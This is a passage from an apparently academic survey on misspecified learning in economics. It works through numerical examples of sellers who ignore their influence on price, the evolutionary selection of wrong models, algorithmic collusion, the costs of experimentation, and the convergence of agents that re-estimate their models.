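At $k = 0$, seller 1 treats the signal as exogenous and overproduces so heavily that it loses even though seller 2 cuts back. At $k = 2/3$, seller 1 overproduces only slightly, seller 2 still cuts back, and seller 1 earns more than it would with a correct belief. Seller 1 has this advantage for any $k$ between about 0.41 and 1.

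The best value is two-thirds because seller 2 cuts its output by a third of a unit for every unit that seller 1 adds, so the price falls by only two-thirds once seller 2 has adjusted. At that value, seller 1 also estimates that the price would be 8 if it produced nothing. Its equation, $8 - \tfrac23 q_1$, gives the exact price after seller 2 responds and is wrong only about what would happen if seller 2's output stayed fixed.

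A seller that knew the market would have trouble imitating this. With seller 2 producing 2.86 units, it would see that cutting its own output to 3.05 would raise its profit to 13.93 if seller 2 didn't respond. But seller 2 would respond, and the two would drift back to 3 units each. The mistaken belief works as a commitment because the seller that holds it doesn't see that it could gain by cutting output.

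If both sellers ignore their influence, each makes 4 units and earns 8. A seller earns more by knowing its influence, whether its rival knows its own (13.5 against 11.52) or not (8.64 against 8). But when only one seller knows, the one that ignores its influence earns more than its informed rival (11.52 against 8.64). If a firm's survival depends on earning more than its one direct competitor, the error could spread even though it lowers the profits of every firm that makes it.

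### Which wrong models survive

*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies this kind of selection. Members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a game. Some have a correct model, and a few newcomers have a wrong one. Each group believes whichever hypothesis in its model best fits its own data, and acts on it. The newcomers' model spreads if their true average payoff is higher than the other members'.

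In He and Libgober's main example, two sellers have a constant cost per unit. The newcomers are wrong about how steeply the price falls with total output, and estimate the rest of the demand equation from prices. The most successful newcomers believe the slope is half as steep as it is. Suppose the price would exceed unit cost by 12 at zero output, and each unit lowers it by 1. Sellers with the correct model then earn 16 against each other, while newcomers who believe the slope is one half earn 18 against them. The most successful slope is one half here and two-thirds in the market above because a rival with a constant unit cost cuts output by half a unit for each unit the newcomer adds.

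A seller using the fully exogenous model makes no profit in this example. As the believed slope approaches zero, the newcomer's output approaches 12, its rival stops producing, and the price falls to unit cost. Selection favours sellers that somewhat underestimate their influence, but it would eliminate those that ignored it.

An almost opposite mistake, which He and Libgober call an illusion of control, does as well as the best slope. The agent thinks the outcome depends only on its own action. He and Libgober build such a model by assigning to each action the outcome that would follow if the opponent made its best reply. An agent with this model chooses the Stackelberg action, which is the best action for a leader who moves first and can't change its mind. If the true game varies, the model can include one such illusion for each game, and the agent uses data to pick the right one. They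 prove that, under certain conditions, agents with such models can invade a population with correct models unless that population already earns the leader's payoff in every game.

All these gains come from the opponents' response, so if payoffs don't depend on what others do, no wrong model can beat the correct one. The opponents must also be able to recognise whom they are facing. In the two-seller market, suppose nearly all sellers have the correct belief and nobody can tell the others apart. Everyone then meets a rival that makes 3 units, and a seller with $k = 2/3$ makes 3.38 units and earns 13.29, less than the 13.5 earned by a seller with the correct belief. He and Libgober note that results can change dramatically when players can't observe their opponent's group. If there is only one game and players can see their opponents' actions but not their group, a wrong model can't strictly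 outperform the correct one.

Whether a wrong model succeeds can also depend on how common it is, because that affects the data its adherents learn from. He and Libgober show this with an investment game structured as a prisoner's dilemma. With one set of numbers that meets their conditions, two players each invest 1 or 2, on average the return per unit invested equals the total investment, and investing 2 costs an extra 5.5. Each player earns 2 if both invest 1, and 2.5 if both invest 2. If only one invests 2, that player earns 0.5 and the other earns 3.

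The newcomers believe that the return is $b$ times total investment, minus 6, and estimate $b$, which is really 1. When they are rare, they mostly meet people who invest 1, so they estimate $b$ at 3, invest 2 and earn 0.5. When they are common, they mostly meet each other, estimate $b$ at 2.5, and invest 2 with their own kind but 1 with outsiders. They then earn 2.5, while the few people with correct models earn 2. The newcomers cooperate because they overestimate their influence. Each thinks that cutting its investment to 1 would reduce its payoff to 1.5, but its payoff would rise to 3.

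### Rivals who know the agent's model

An informed rival can learn how the exogenous seller's output responds to its own and plan around that response, rather than only reply to the seller's current output. For any rival output $q_2$, the exogenous seller settles at $(12 - q_2)/2$ units, so each unit the rival adds lowers the price by only half a unit of money. The rival therefore makes 3 units instead of 2.4 and waits while seller 1 adjusts to the lower prices and settles at 4.5 units. The rival's profit rises from 8.64 to 9, and seller 1's falls from 11.52 to 10.125.

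The rival gains from the error only in a limited sense. It responds as well as it can to the uninformed seller, but it would earn more, 13.71, by moving first against an informed seller, who wouldn't flood the market.

*Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a general result on what a planner can get from learners with no internal regret, who would not have gained by replacing one of their actions with another wherever they used it. If the planner keeps to one mixed action, the learners' moves settle among the correlated equilibria of the game that this action leaves them to play. The planner can therefore guarantee itself the payoff from whichever of these equilibria is worst for it, and can choose the mixed action that makes this payoff highest. In hawk–dove with a single learner, the planner plays hawk every round, the learner comes to play dove, and the planner earns 7. In the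 prisoner's dilemma, the planner has nothing to exploit, because the learner defects whatever the planner does.

A third-party designer may prefer to steer agents with simplified models by slightly distorting what they observe, leaving their incentives and models unchanged. Zhu and Han (2026) call this "cognitive arbitrage" in *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games*. In their game, each agent sees a noisy total of its neighbours' actions and chooses its own action to minimise a quadratic cost.

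The simplest agents in that game treat the total as a constant plus noise. Zhu and Han show that this does them no harm when nobody interferes. An agent's own action isn't part of its signal, so the constant it estimates is the one it needs, and the agents reach the Nash equilibrium. But the same assumption makes them easy to manipulate. If the designer adds $d$ to everything an agent with cost parameter $r$ observes, the agent lowers its action by $d/r$ before its neighbours respond.

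In the two-seller market, such a distortion may help its victim. Suppose someone understates the prices reported to seller 1, the exogenous seller, by 1. Seller 1 then thinks the market is weaker than it is and makes 4.2 units instead of 4.8, while its informed rival makes 2.6. The true price rises to 5.2, which raises seller 1's profit from 11.52 to 13.02 and the rival's from 8.64 to 10.14, both at the buyers' expense. The deception would fail if seller 1 compared its revenue with the reported prices.

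### Pricing algorithms that ignore rivals

Some pricing software tries different prices, records the profits, and treats whatever competitors do as background noise. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated competing sellers that used algorithms of this kind. When demand was so noisy that each trial revealed little, prices settled near the Nash level. When trials were informative, the sellers' price experiments became correlated and prices settled higher, in some cases as high as a monopolist would have set them.

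The two-seller market shows how synchronised experiments can do this, although its sellers choose outputs rather than prices. Each seller varies its output and measures how the price changes, without observing its rival's output. If the rival's output tends to rise by $c$ units whenever the seller's own rises by 1, the seller measures a slope of $1 + c$ and attributes the whole fall in price to its own output.

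| How the sellers vary output | Measured slope | Output each | Price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, assuming no influence | none | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Independently | 1 | 3 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Partly together ($c = 0.5$) | 1.5 | 2.67 | 6.67 | 14.22 |
| In perfect step ($c = 1$) | 2 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.4 |

The last row shows the most that the two could earn by agreeing on a common output. They reach it without communicating or knowing that the other exists. Each overestimates its own influence, as the investors did, and so holds back its output.

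Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) later found a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Naive Algorithmic Collusion*, they studied learners that see only their own payoffs and know nothing about their opponents, and some of these learn to cooperate. The simplest case is a pair of identical learners with no randomness, which always make the same move as each other. Each observes a payoff of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so both cooperate. If they tried their moves independently at random, cooperation would average 1.5 and defection 3, and both would defect.

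Cooperation of this kind is fragile. Either learner could earn 5 by defecting alone, so each has an ordinary regret of 2 a round, and algorithms that guarantee low ordinary regret can't keep cooperating. Douglas and colleagues found that the outcome depended heavily on which algorithm the players used. They also point out that a rule against using competitors' prices would not prevent collusion between learners that never look at those prices.

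## Informational errors: misread evidence and missing experiments

A model that treats observed signals as exogenous also distorts what an agent learns. The agent mistakes the effects of its own actions for evidence about the environment, and the model gives it no reason to run the experiments that would correct this mistake.

### Reading one's own effect as news

Suppose the seller with cost $q^2/2$ and average price $12 - q$ has been making 4 units at an average price of 8. It raises output to 6, and the average price falls to 6. Demand hasn't changed, but the seller's model contains only one number, the average price $m$, so the seller can only account for the lower price by reducing $m$ from 8 to 6, and it concludes that demand has weakened.

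The seller now has a reason not to return to 4 units, because at a price of 6 it expects to earn less from 4 units than from 6 units. If it did return, the price would go back to 8, and the seller would conclude that demand had recovered.

The seller also misreads real changes in demand. Suppose buyers become willing to pay 2 more at every quantity, so the average price is $14 - q$. With output at 6, the price jumps from 6 to 8. The seller expands and settles at 7 units and a price of 7. It thinks that demand has risen by 1 and that half of the jump was temporary. In fact the whole increase in demand has lasted, and the seller's extra unit has lowered the price by 1.

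These errors do most harm when the seller bases a large decision on them. At rest, with average price $12 - q$, it earns 18 per period, and it may reason that a second, identical plant would earn another 18. With two plants, each making as many units as the price the seller expects, that expectation is right only at a price of 4. Each plant then makes 4 units and earns 8. The total is 16, less than the first plant earned alone, before counting what the second one cost to build. To the seller, it looks as though demand fell just after it expanded. (A seller that knew its influence would earn 24 with one plant and 28.8 with two, so the second plant would be worth 4.8 a period to it.)

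### Why no experiment looks worthwhile

A Bayesian agent multiplies its prior probability for each hypothesis $\theta$ by the probability that $\theta$ assigned to the observed signal. In an exogenous model, that probability is $P_\theta(s)$, which does not depend on the agent's action, so the agent expects to learn the same amount about $\theta$ whatever it does.

The seller still values information. Suppose it thinks the average price is equally likely to be 5 or 7. Without knowing which, it makes 6 units and expects to earn 18 per period. If it knew, it would earn 12.5 in one case and 24.5 in the other, or 18.5 on average, so the knowledge is worth 0.5 per period. But the seller expects to get this knowledge free by watching prices while it makes 6 units. It calculates that moving $d$ units away from its preferred output would cost $d^2/2$ per period and bring no extra information.

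The argument assumes that the agent sees the signal no matter how the agent acts. A shopkeeper who records sales rather than demand, and who orders only five units, can't see how many more customers would have bought. The shopkeeper may correctly believe that orders don't affect demand and still have a reason to order more than usual now and then, to learn how much demand there is.

Esponda and Pouzo distinguish static from dynamic problems for agents who think that different actions reveal different information. In a static problem, where periods are linked only by what the agent learns, an experiment can't have negative value apart from what the agent gives up to run it, because the agent can always ignore the result. In a dynamic problem the value can be negative, because the observation that informs the agent is also the state in which it must act next. For patient agents, they therefore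 consider only steady states with "exhaustive learning", in which the agent perceives that it has nothing left to learn.

A seller that is sure of its average price of 6 meets this condition, although it knows nothing about its influence on the price. Esponda and Pouzo also define a stricter equilibrium that is robust to experimentation, but experimenting wouldn't help the seller. If its output varied slightly at random around 6, the price would still average 6, and $m = 6$ would still be the best fit. Experiments help only if the agent is considering a hypothesis that the results could support.

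Without experiments, an agent can get stuck in a bad position even if it started with optimistic beliefs. In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) study which Berk–Nash equilibria (where the agent does best given its best-fitting hypothesis) an agent can end up in. They call an equilibrium uniformly strict, roughly, when its action is the only best choice under every best-fitting hypothesis. If the agent believes that outcomes are exogenous, it has a positive probability of ending up in each uniformly strict equilibrium, whatever its initial beliefs.

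For example, suppose a seller's product becomes more attractive as more people use it, so that its average price equals the quantity sold. The seller can make 1 unit or 3, at cost $q^2/2$. If it makes 1, the price averages 1 and it earns 0.5 on average, but it expects that making 3 at that price would lose 1.5. If it makes 3, the price averages 3 and it earns 4.5 on average. Both outputs are uniformly strict equilibria. A seller that starts out optimistic but sees a run of low prices may cut its output to 1 and never learn that it could earn 4 more per period by making 3.

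### What the records can show

If output never varies, even long records can't show its effect on price. A seller that has always made 6 units and received an average price of 6 has data that fit every line of the form $6 + b(6 - q)$. The best output is 6 if $b$ is 0, 4 if $b$ is 1, and about 3.3 if $b$ is 5. Statisticians say the data do not *identify* $b$.

Output may also vary for reasons unrelated to learning. For example, the seller whose costs change at random makes 6 units when its cost is low, at an average price of 6, and 4 units when its cost is high, at an average price of 8. Those records do contain the effect of output on price, but the exogenous model has no parameter for it.

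An economist with the same records could estimate the slope correctly only if costs were not linked to demand in some other way. If costs are high because wages are high, and people with higher wages buy more, then part of the extra 2 in price comes from demand. The economist couldn't tell the two explanations apart from the records alone, because cost and output always change together.

Deliberate, random changes in output avoid this problem because they are unrelated to wages or demand. They also let the seller decide how much output varies.

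The seller with changing costs could find its error in ordinary records, without the active probing that Arslan and Yüksel consider necessary. Probing isn't always sufficient either, because the seller learns nothing useful from varying its output unless it compares output with price. Suppose the price has noise of standard deviation 1, and the seller varies its output randomly around 6 with a standard deviation of 0.25 but looks only at prices. It can notice only that their standard deviation has risen from 1 to 1.03. It would need about 4,000 periods to detect that reliably, and it would probably attribute the rise to a more volatile market.

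### A test and its cost

With that comparison, the same random changes give an answer much sooner. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in the price and $\tau$ that of the output changes. If the seller regresses price on output over $n$ periods, the standard error of the slope is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\tau\sqrt n}.$$

A test at the 5% level finds an effect when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to find a real effect 80% of the time (statisticians call this 80% power), the true slope must be about $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors from zero. The seller therefore needs

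$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{b\,\tau}\right)^2$$

periods. With $b = 1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\tau = 0.25$, that comes to about 125.

True profit is $12q - (b + \tfrac12)q^2$, so randomly varying output around any level lowers profit by an average of $(b + \tfrac12)\tau^2$ per period. Here that is 0.094 per period, or about 12 for the whole test. Once the seller corrects its model, it earns 24 per period instead of 18, so the extra profit covers the cost of the test in two periods.

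The seller also needs a usable estimate of $b$, not just evidence that $b$ isn't zero. After 125 periods the standard error is 0.36. If the estimate were too low by that amount, the seller would make 4.3 units instead of 4, and if it were too high by that amount, 3.8. In either case the seller would still gain more than 5.8 of the available 6.

Making the output changes larger doesn't alter the total cost, because the cost per period is proportional to $\tau^2$ and the number of periods is proportional to $1/\tau^2$. At $\tau = 1$, the test takes about 8 periods and costs 1.5 per period, provided the seller already knows how noisy the price is. Larger changes shorten the test, but the price may not respond linearly over the wider range.

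The size of $b$ matters far more. Multiplying the number of periods by the cost of each gives a total of $7.84\,\sigma^2(b + \tfrac12)/b^2$:

| $b$ | Periods needed at $\tau = 0.25$ | Total cost of the test | Gain per period afterwards | Periods to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 31 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 12,500 | 470 | 0.496 | 950 |
| 0.01 | 1.25 million | 40,000 | 0.0069 | 5.8 million |

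When $b$ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the cost and cuts the gain to about a quarter, so the seller takes about 16 times as long to recover the cost. A seller with little influence is right not to test for it, even though its model is wrong. A seller with a lot of influence should test, but it can't tell from its exogenous model that its influence is large.

A seller that suspects any influence on the price can do better still. It will usually know the direction, since extra supply is unlikely to raise the price, so it can test only lower outputs. Suppose it makes 5 units in a random half of the periods and 6 in the rest. The test then takes about 31 periods. If $b = 1$, the test is profitable from the start, because 5 units earn 22.5, and the seller gains about 70 during the test. If the price is fixed at 6, each period at 5 units costs 0.5, for a total of about 8.

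### When output already follows demand

So far, demand has been unrelated to the seller's choice of output. In practice, sellers make more when they expect to sell more, so even a seller that tries to measure its own influence may get it wrong.

Let the price be $12 - q + v + \varepsilon$, where $v$ is news about demand, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, that the seller sees before it chooses its output. The seller treats the price as exogenous but lets its forecast depend on the news. Its forecast settles at $6 + v/2$, and it makes $6 + v/2$ units. The price then averages $6 + v/2$, so the forecast is right for every value of $v$, even though the seller believes that demand responds only half as strongly to the news as it does.

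In these records, price equals output plus noise. A seller that regressed price on output would get a slope of $+1$ and conclude that each extra unit raises the price by 1, when it actually lowers the price by 1. Strong demand raises both output and price, so $v$ is a confounder, and in the regression its effect outweighs the effect of the extra supply.

Random changes don't solve this problem if the seller analyses them carelessly. If it adds changes of standard deviation 0.25 to its usual output and regresses price on total output, the slope is still $+0.6$, because most of the variation in output still comes from the news. The seller can get the right answer by adding the news to the regression, which takes about 125 periods, as before. It can also regress price on only the random part of its output. This takes about 157 periods, because the effect of the news now counts as noise, but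 it works even if the news was a manager's hunch that nobody wrote down.

Agents can misread such data even when they have no influence over the confounder. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who doesn't realise that she is more likely to lose her job when new jobs are scarce. Because she does much of her searching at those times, she becomes too pessimistic about her chances and accepts wages that are too low. In another example, an investor faces shocks to her needs and to the productivity of her investments, and wrongly believes the two are independent. If they are positively correlated, she invests more when productivity is low, so her largest investments give the poorest returns. She therefore underestimates productivity and invests too little.

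### Looking in the wrong period

An agent that looks for its influence may miss it because the effect comes later than the agent expects. Suppose this period's price is 12 minus *last* period's output, and the seller alternates between 4 units and 8. The price is then 8 whenever the seller makes 8, because it made 4 the period before, and 4 whenever it makes 4. A seller that compares each price with the same period's output again finds a slope of $+1$. If it had chosen its output at random each period, the same comparison would give a slope of zero, and it would conclude that it had no influence.

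Li and Pei (2020), in *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags*, study an agent that is wrong only about the delay between its actions and their outcomes. Outcomes depend on its action $k^*$ periods ago, but it believes they depend on its action $k'$ periods ago. It considers several hypotheses about each action's effects, including the true one, and updates by Bayes' rule. In one example, a manager divides resources between production and research without knowing how long research takes to produce benefits.

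If the agent's action settles down, the mistake does no lasting harm. The action $k^*$ periods ago is then the same as the action $k'$ periods ago, so the agent credits the right one and learns the truth. Li and Pei prove that the agent's action can settle only on the best one. But if the agent keeps switching, it credits each new action with the results of the old one, and this can outweigh what it learns between switches. For some true processes and starting beliefs, the share of periods in which it takes the best action is arbitrarily close to zero. These results hold when payoffs depend only on outcomes, or when actions differ little in cost.

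Settling on a steady output does not help the exogenous seller as it helps Li and Pei's agent, which has the truth among its hypotheses and needs only consistent data to find it. None of the exogenous seller's hypotheses is true, and a steady output removes the evidence that might have made it look for a true one.

### When an agent gives up its model

Most of the theory so far assumes that the agent never questions its model. Research on why some wrong models survive and others don't is newer, according to Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) gives the agent a second model to compare with the first.

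Ba's agent uses one model at a time. After each period it computes the Bayes factor, which is the probability of all the data so far under the rival model divided by their probability under the current model. Each probability is an average over the model's hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities. The agent switches when the factor exceeds a threshold $\alpha > 1$ and switches back if the factor falls below $1/\alpha$. Ba notes that statisticians have recommended a threshold of 20 for strong evidence.

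A model persists against a rival if the agent has a positive probability of eventually using the model forever. Ba proves that a model can persist against every rival, given suitable prior beliefs, exactly when it has a self-confirming equilibrium (where its predictions are right for every action in use) that the agent can settle into. The condition doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so even an agent that is very reluctant to switch will at some point abandon a model that fails the condition, provided the agent has a correct model to compare it with.

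By this standard, whether a seller keeps the exogenous model depends on the market. The seller that can choose any output has a self-confirming equilibrium at 6 units. With output fixed there, the exogenous model and the true one predict the same prices, so the Bayes factor does not keep growing in favor of the true model. The seller that can make only 4 or 8 units has no such equilibrium, because it keeps switching between the two outputs and no single $m$ is right for both. With noise of standard deviation 1, the Bayes factor for a rival model that gets both average prices right typically passes a threshold of 20 within about two periods.

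The rival model doesn't have to be entirely correct. Ba shows that a model with no suitable equilibrium also loses to rivals very close to it, since shifting each of its predictions slightly towards the truth improves the fit. But the theorem allows small changes in any direction, so an agent that considers only other exogenous models with better price forecasts may never try the change it needs.

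Ba's second main result gives the prior probability a model needs to persist. The theorems assume finitely many actions and hypotheses, so suppose the seller makes whole units and initially considers every whole-number average price $m$ from 1 to 12 equally likely. Only $m = 6$ supports the equilibrium. Under conditions that hold here, the exogenous model can persist against every rival if and only if the prior probability of $m = 6$ is at least $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the threshold. That probability is 1/12, or about 8.3%. It exceeds the 5% required when $\alpha = 20$, so the model can then persist even against the true model, but it falls short of the 10% required when $\alpha = 10$.

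It fails at the lower threshold for reasons that have little to do with influence. Suppose output stays at 6 and the rival is the true price equation. The Bayes factor approaches 12, because the rival was right from the start while the seller spread its belief over twelve prices. A rival that always predicted an average price of 6 would do just as well, even though it is as wrong about influence as the seller's own model. An agent can therefore switch models without correcting its error about influence.

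A little variation in output provides much more evidence. Suppose a breakdown cuts output to 4 units in one period, the seller makes up for it with 8 in the next, and the prices are 8 and 4. After those two periods, the Bayes factor in favour of the true equation is about 370. But the seller can use this evidence only if it has that equation in mind and has recorded its outputs alongside its prices. Ba mentions related work by Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, in which people attend only to data that their current model treats as relevant. A seller that treats the price as exogenous considers past output irrelevant to it.

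In Ba's example, an artist misjudges his talent. He chooses an effort $a$ of 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of $a(a + 0.5)$, and his sales average $(a + \text{talent}) \times \text{demand}$. His true talent is 1 and true demand is 2, so his best effort is 1. He is certain about his talent and estimates demand from his sales.

If he thinks his talent is 2, his sales disappoint him and he blames weak demand. He works less, which lowers his estimate of demand further, until he makes no effort and believes demand is 1. He then expects sales of $(0+2) \times 1 = 2$, and he gets $(0+1) \times 2 = 2$. His model fits his sales, so it can persist, although he earns 2 when he could earn 2.5. If he thinks his talent is 0, his estimate of demand never settles. At an effort of 1, he infers a demand of 4 from his sales, which makes an effort of 2 look best. At an effort of 2, he infers a demand of 3, which makes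 an effort of 1 look best. He keeps changing his effort, and because no single level of demand explains all his sales, he eventually gives up the belief if he has a correct model to compare it with. Ba concludes that overconfidence tends to be more robust than underconfidence.

In Cho and Kasa (2015), *Learning and Model Validation*, the agent instead tests its model without comparing it to a rival. Each period it applies a specification test, keeps the model if it passes and chooses another if it fails. If the agent revises its estimates slowly enough, it uses one model almost always. The exogenous seller at 6 units would pass any such test, apart from the occasional false alarm. The seller with two batch sizes would fail a test that checked whether output helps to predict the price.

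*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies an agent that fears it has left out the true model and hedges against this. The fear fades when one of the agent's models explains past observations well. The seller at 6 units would lose almost all of this fear, because the exogenous model explains every price the seller has seen, even though the seller keeps losing 6 a period.

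## What re-estimating the model under one's own policy repairs

An agent that keeps treating the signal as exogenous can still re-estimate its model. It estimates how the signal behaves, chooses the best policy for that estimate, acts, and estimates again from the data the new policy produces. If this loop converges, the agent's forecasts become correct for its final policy. They can still be wrong for every other policy, so the final policy may be a poor one.

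### A seller that trusts the last price

Take the seller with cost $q^2/2$ and price $12 - bq + \varepsilon$, and leave out the noise for now. Suppose it expects each price to equal the last one. It makes $m_t$ units when it expects a price of $m_t$, so its next estimate is

$$m_{t+1} = 12 - b\,m_t.$$

With $b = 0.5$ and a first estimate of 12, the loop runs as follows:

| Round | Expected price, and output | Actual price | Expected profit | Actual profit |
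|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 72 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 40.5 | 27 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 8.25 | 28.1 | 33.8 |
| At rest | 8 | 8 | 32 | 32 |

The estimate overshoots 8 each time, but by half as much as before. The gap between expected and actual profit shrinks to zero.

Profit itself doesn't improve steadily. In the second round the seller happens to make 6 units, which is its best output, and earns 36. But it had expected a price of 6 and got 9, so it raises its estimate and makes more units. A seller with this model can't stay at the best output, because its forecast is wrong there and the loop removes forecast errors.

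If $b = 1$, the estimates keep alternating between 12 and 0. The seller loses 72 every time it makes 12 units and earns nothing in the other periods. If $b = 1.5$, even a seller that starts near its resting point of 4.8 moves away from it: 5, 4.5, 5.25, 4.1, 5.8.

In general, each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by $-b$, so the loop converges only if $b$ is below 1. If the cost is $cq^2/2$, the factor is $-b/c$, so the loop converges only if $b$ is below $c$. A seller at the resting point loses a share $(b/(b+c))^2$ of its best possible profit, which is less than a quarter whenever $b$ is below $c$. Swings that don't die out therefore indicate a larger error in the model.

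With many sellers, we can't tell much about any one seller's model from the swings. In the earlier market of a hundred sellers, each moves the price by only 0.01 per unit, so each has a nearly correct model. But if they all expect the last price to repeat, each makes 12 units, then none, then 12 again.

### Averaging all past prices

A seller can steady the loop by using the average of all past prices. Its estimate then moves only part of the way towards each new price:

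$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \frac{12 - b\,m_t - m_t}{t+1}.$$

With $b = 1$ and a first price of 12, the second price is 0, and the average is 6 and stays there. The loop converges even at $b = 3$. Starting from a price of 4, the seller sees prices of 4, 0, 6 and 2, and its running averages are 4, 2, 3.33 and 3. The price at 3 units is 3, so the average stays at 3.

Averaging removes the swings but doesn't correct the model that caused them. At $b = 3$, the seller's records now look stable, but it earns 4.5 per period when it could earn 10.3.

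Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021), in *Convergence in models of misspecified learning*, prove a general result of this kind for Bayesian agents with continuous actions whose belief can be summarized by one number. Each new observation moves that number by order $1/t$, so the noise averages out and the belief follows its expected path. They define the agent's mean surprise as the average signal it would see when acting on a belief, minus the signal it expects. For the seller this is $12 - (1+b)m$. Under their conditions the belief converges with probability 1, and only to a point where the mean surprise changes from positive to negative as the belief rises. The seller has one such point, at $12/(1+b)$.

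Other agents have several policies under which their forecasts are correct. Suppose the seller whose product becomes more attractive as more people use it can now choose any output, and outputs of 1, 2 and 3 each bring an average price equal to the output. If the average price is higher than the output everywhere between 2 and 3, a seller that starts slightly above 2 sees better prices than it expected and moves up to 3, where its forecasts are correct. If the average price is lower than the output everywhere between 1 and 2, a seller that starts slightly below 2 moves down to 1, where its forecasts are also correct.

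A long average also adapts slowly. If demand rises by 2 after a thousand periods, a seller with $b = 1$ needs another 414 periods to move its estimate halfway to the new resting point. If each new price instead had a fixed weight of 0.1, the estimate would move about halfway in three periods, but it would never settle. With noise of standard deviation 1 in the price, it would keep varying around the resting point with a standard deviation of about 0.17.

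### Right for one policy, wrong for the others

Let $z$ be the agent's memory of past signals, and $\sigma(z)[a]$ the probability that its policy then takes action $a$. The frequency it records for signal $s$ after memory $z$ is

$$\mu(z)[s] = \sum_a \sigma(z)[a]\,P_\sigma(s \mid z, a),$$

where $P_\sigma$ gives the true probabilities when the agent follows $\sigma$. If the policy doesn't randomise, the action follows from the memory, and the sum has only one term, $P_\sigma(s \mid z, \sigma(z))$. The action is missing from the model, but its effect is already in the numbers.

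Re-estimation makes the model right for the current policy, but not for one that would take other actions. Even for actions the agent already takes, the frequencies in $P_\sigma$ may change when it adopts a new policy, because the same memory can go with different hidden states of the environment, depending on what the agent has been doing.

In the market from the previous section where the price is 12 minus *last* period's output, the seller remembers only the last price and has learned that 8 always follows 4 and 4 always follows 8. It makes as many units as the price it expects, so its output alternates between 8 and 4. This keeps the price alternating too, so every forecast is correct.

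Demand appears to this seller to follow a regular cycle, although demand never changes. The seller's profit alternates between 32 and 8, averaging 20, as it expects. If it uses its model to evaluate making 4 units every period, the model still predicts that the price will alternate between 8 and 4, for an average profit of 16. In fact the price would settle at 8 and the seller would earn 24 per period.

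Re-estimation repairs less if the policy randomises, because the recorded frequency is an average over several actions. The seller that tosses a coin to choose between 4 units and 8 keeps expecting 16 and earning 12, however often it re-estimates.

### Where a Bayesian learner can end up

The seller that can make only 4 or 8 units can reach that result without flipping a coin, by averaging past prices. Whenever the average is above 6, it makes 8 units, which lowers the average. Whenever the average is below 6, it makes 4, which raises the average. Its output never settles, but in the long run it makes each batch size half the time.

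In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study learners of this kind by following the share of periods in which the agent has taken each action. They show that the agent's belief eventually concentrates on the hypotheses that best fit its data, weighted by those shares. The belief determines the next action, which changes the shares. They show that the shares converge in some earlier examples where the action never does. This gives mixed policies a new interpretation, in which the mixed equilibrium describes how often the agent takes each action, although the agent never randomises. They also give examples where the shares do not converge.

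Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the action does settle, it must meet a stricter condition than Berk–Nash equilibrium, which requires only one best-fitting hypothesis that favours the action. When several hypotheses fit equally well but predict differently, the action must be a best choice under each of them, because the agent's belief will keep shifting between them.

In one example, a monopolist posts a price of 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 each period to one customer. The most that a customer will pay is spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the monopolist believes that the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The share would be 3/8 under the first hypothesis and 5/8 under the second, so they fit equally badly. A price of 5 is best if the range is 2 to 10, but 4 is best if it is 0 to 8. Eventually a run of customers who don't buy convinces the monopolist that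 the lower range is right, and it cuts its price. The price never settles, although 5 is the only Berk–Nash equilibrium.

As reported in the previous section, agents who believe that outcomes are exogenous can end up in any of their uniformly strict equilibria from any starting belief. In the proof, some finite run of outcomes first leads the agent to take the equilibrium action. While the agent takes that action, the data tend to favour the hypotheses that support it, so there is a positive probability that the agent never stops taking it.

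Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a seller that chooses an output $a$ of 1 or 2 and earns $a(4.5 - a - y)$, where $y$ is a competitor's output, also 1 or 2. The competitor sees $a$ before choosing $y$. It makes 2 units with probability 2/3 if the seller makes 1, and with probability 1/3 if the seller makes 2. The seller believes that the competitor chooses $y$ without seeing $a$.

| Seller's output | Competitor's average output | Seller's true average profit | What it expects from switching |
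|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.17 |

The seller sees no reason to change from either output, and re-estimating makes it more confident in whichever one it is making. To see how quickly this happens, suppose it makes 2 units if it has seen the competitor make 1 unit more often than 2, makes 1 unit if it has seen the opposite, and tosses a coin if the counts are tied. Once the competitor has made 2 units five more times than 1 unit, the seller makes 1 unit, which tends to widen the gap. The chance that the seller will ever settle on the better output is then only 1 in 64.

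### Several agents and weak coupling

When several agents re-estimate their models at once, each agent's new policy changes the data that the others learn from. Hamed and colleagues prove that the cycle of re-estimating models and updating policies still converges if the agents' actions affect their environment weakly enough.

They measure coupling by comparing the true process with a baseline in which actions have no effect. For each state of the environment and each combination of actions, they add up the absolute differences between the true and baseline probabilities of the next state. If the baseline probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and some action makes them 0.7 and 0.3, the sum is 0.2. Let $\varepsilon_\Phi$ bound these sums for the environment, and let $\varepsilon_\varphi$ bound the corresponding sums for each agent's own state. With $N$ agents, the coupling value is

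$$\lambda = \varepsilon_\Phi + N\varepsilon_\varphi.$$

The second term belongs even though each agent correctly models how its actions change its own state, because the agents' states affect the frequencies that they record. Those states influence what the agents do and how often each agent state occurs together with each state of the environment.

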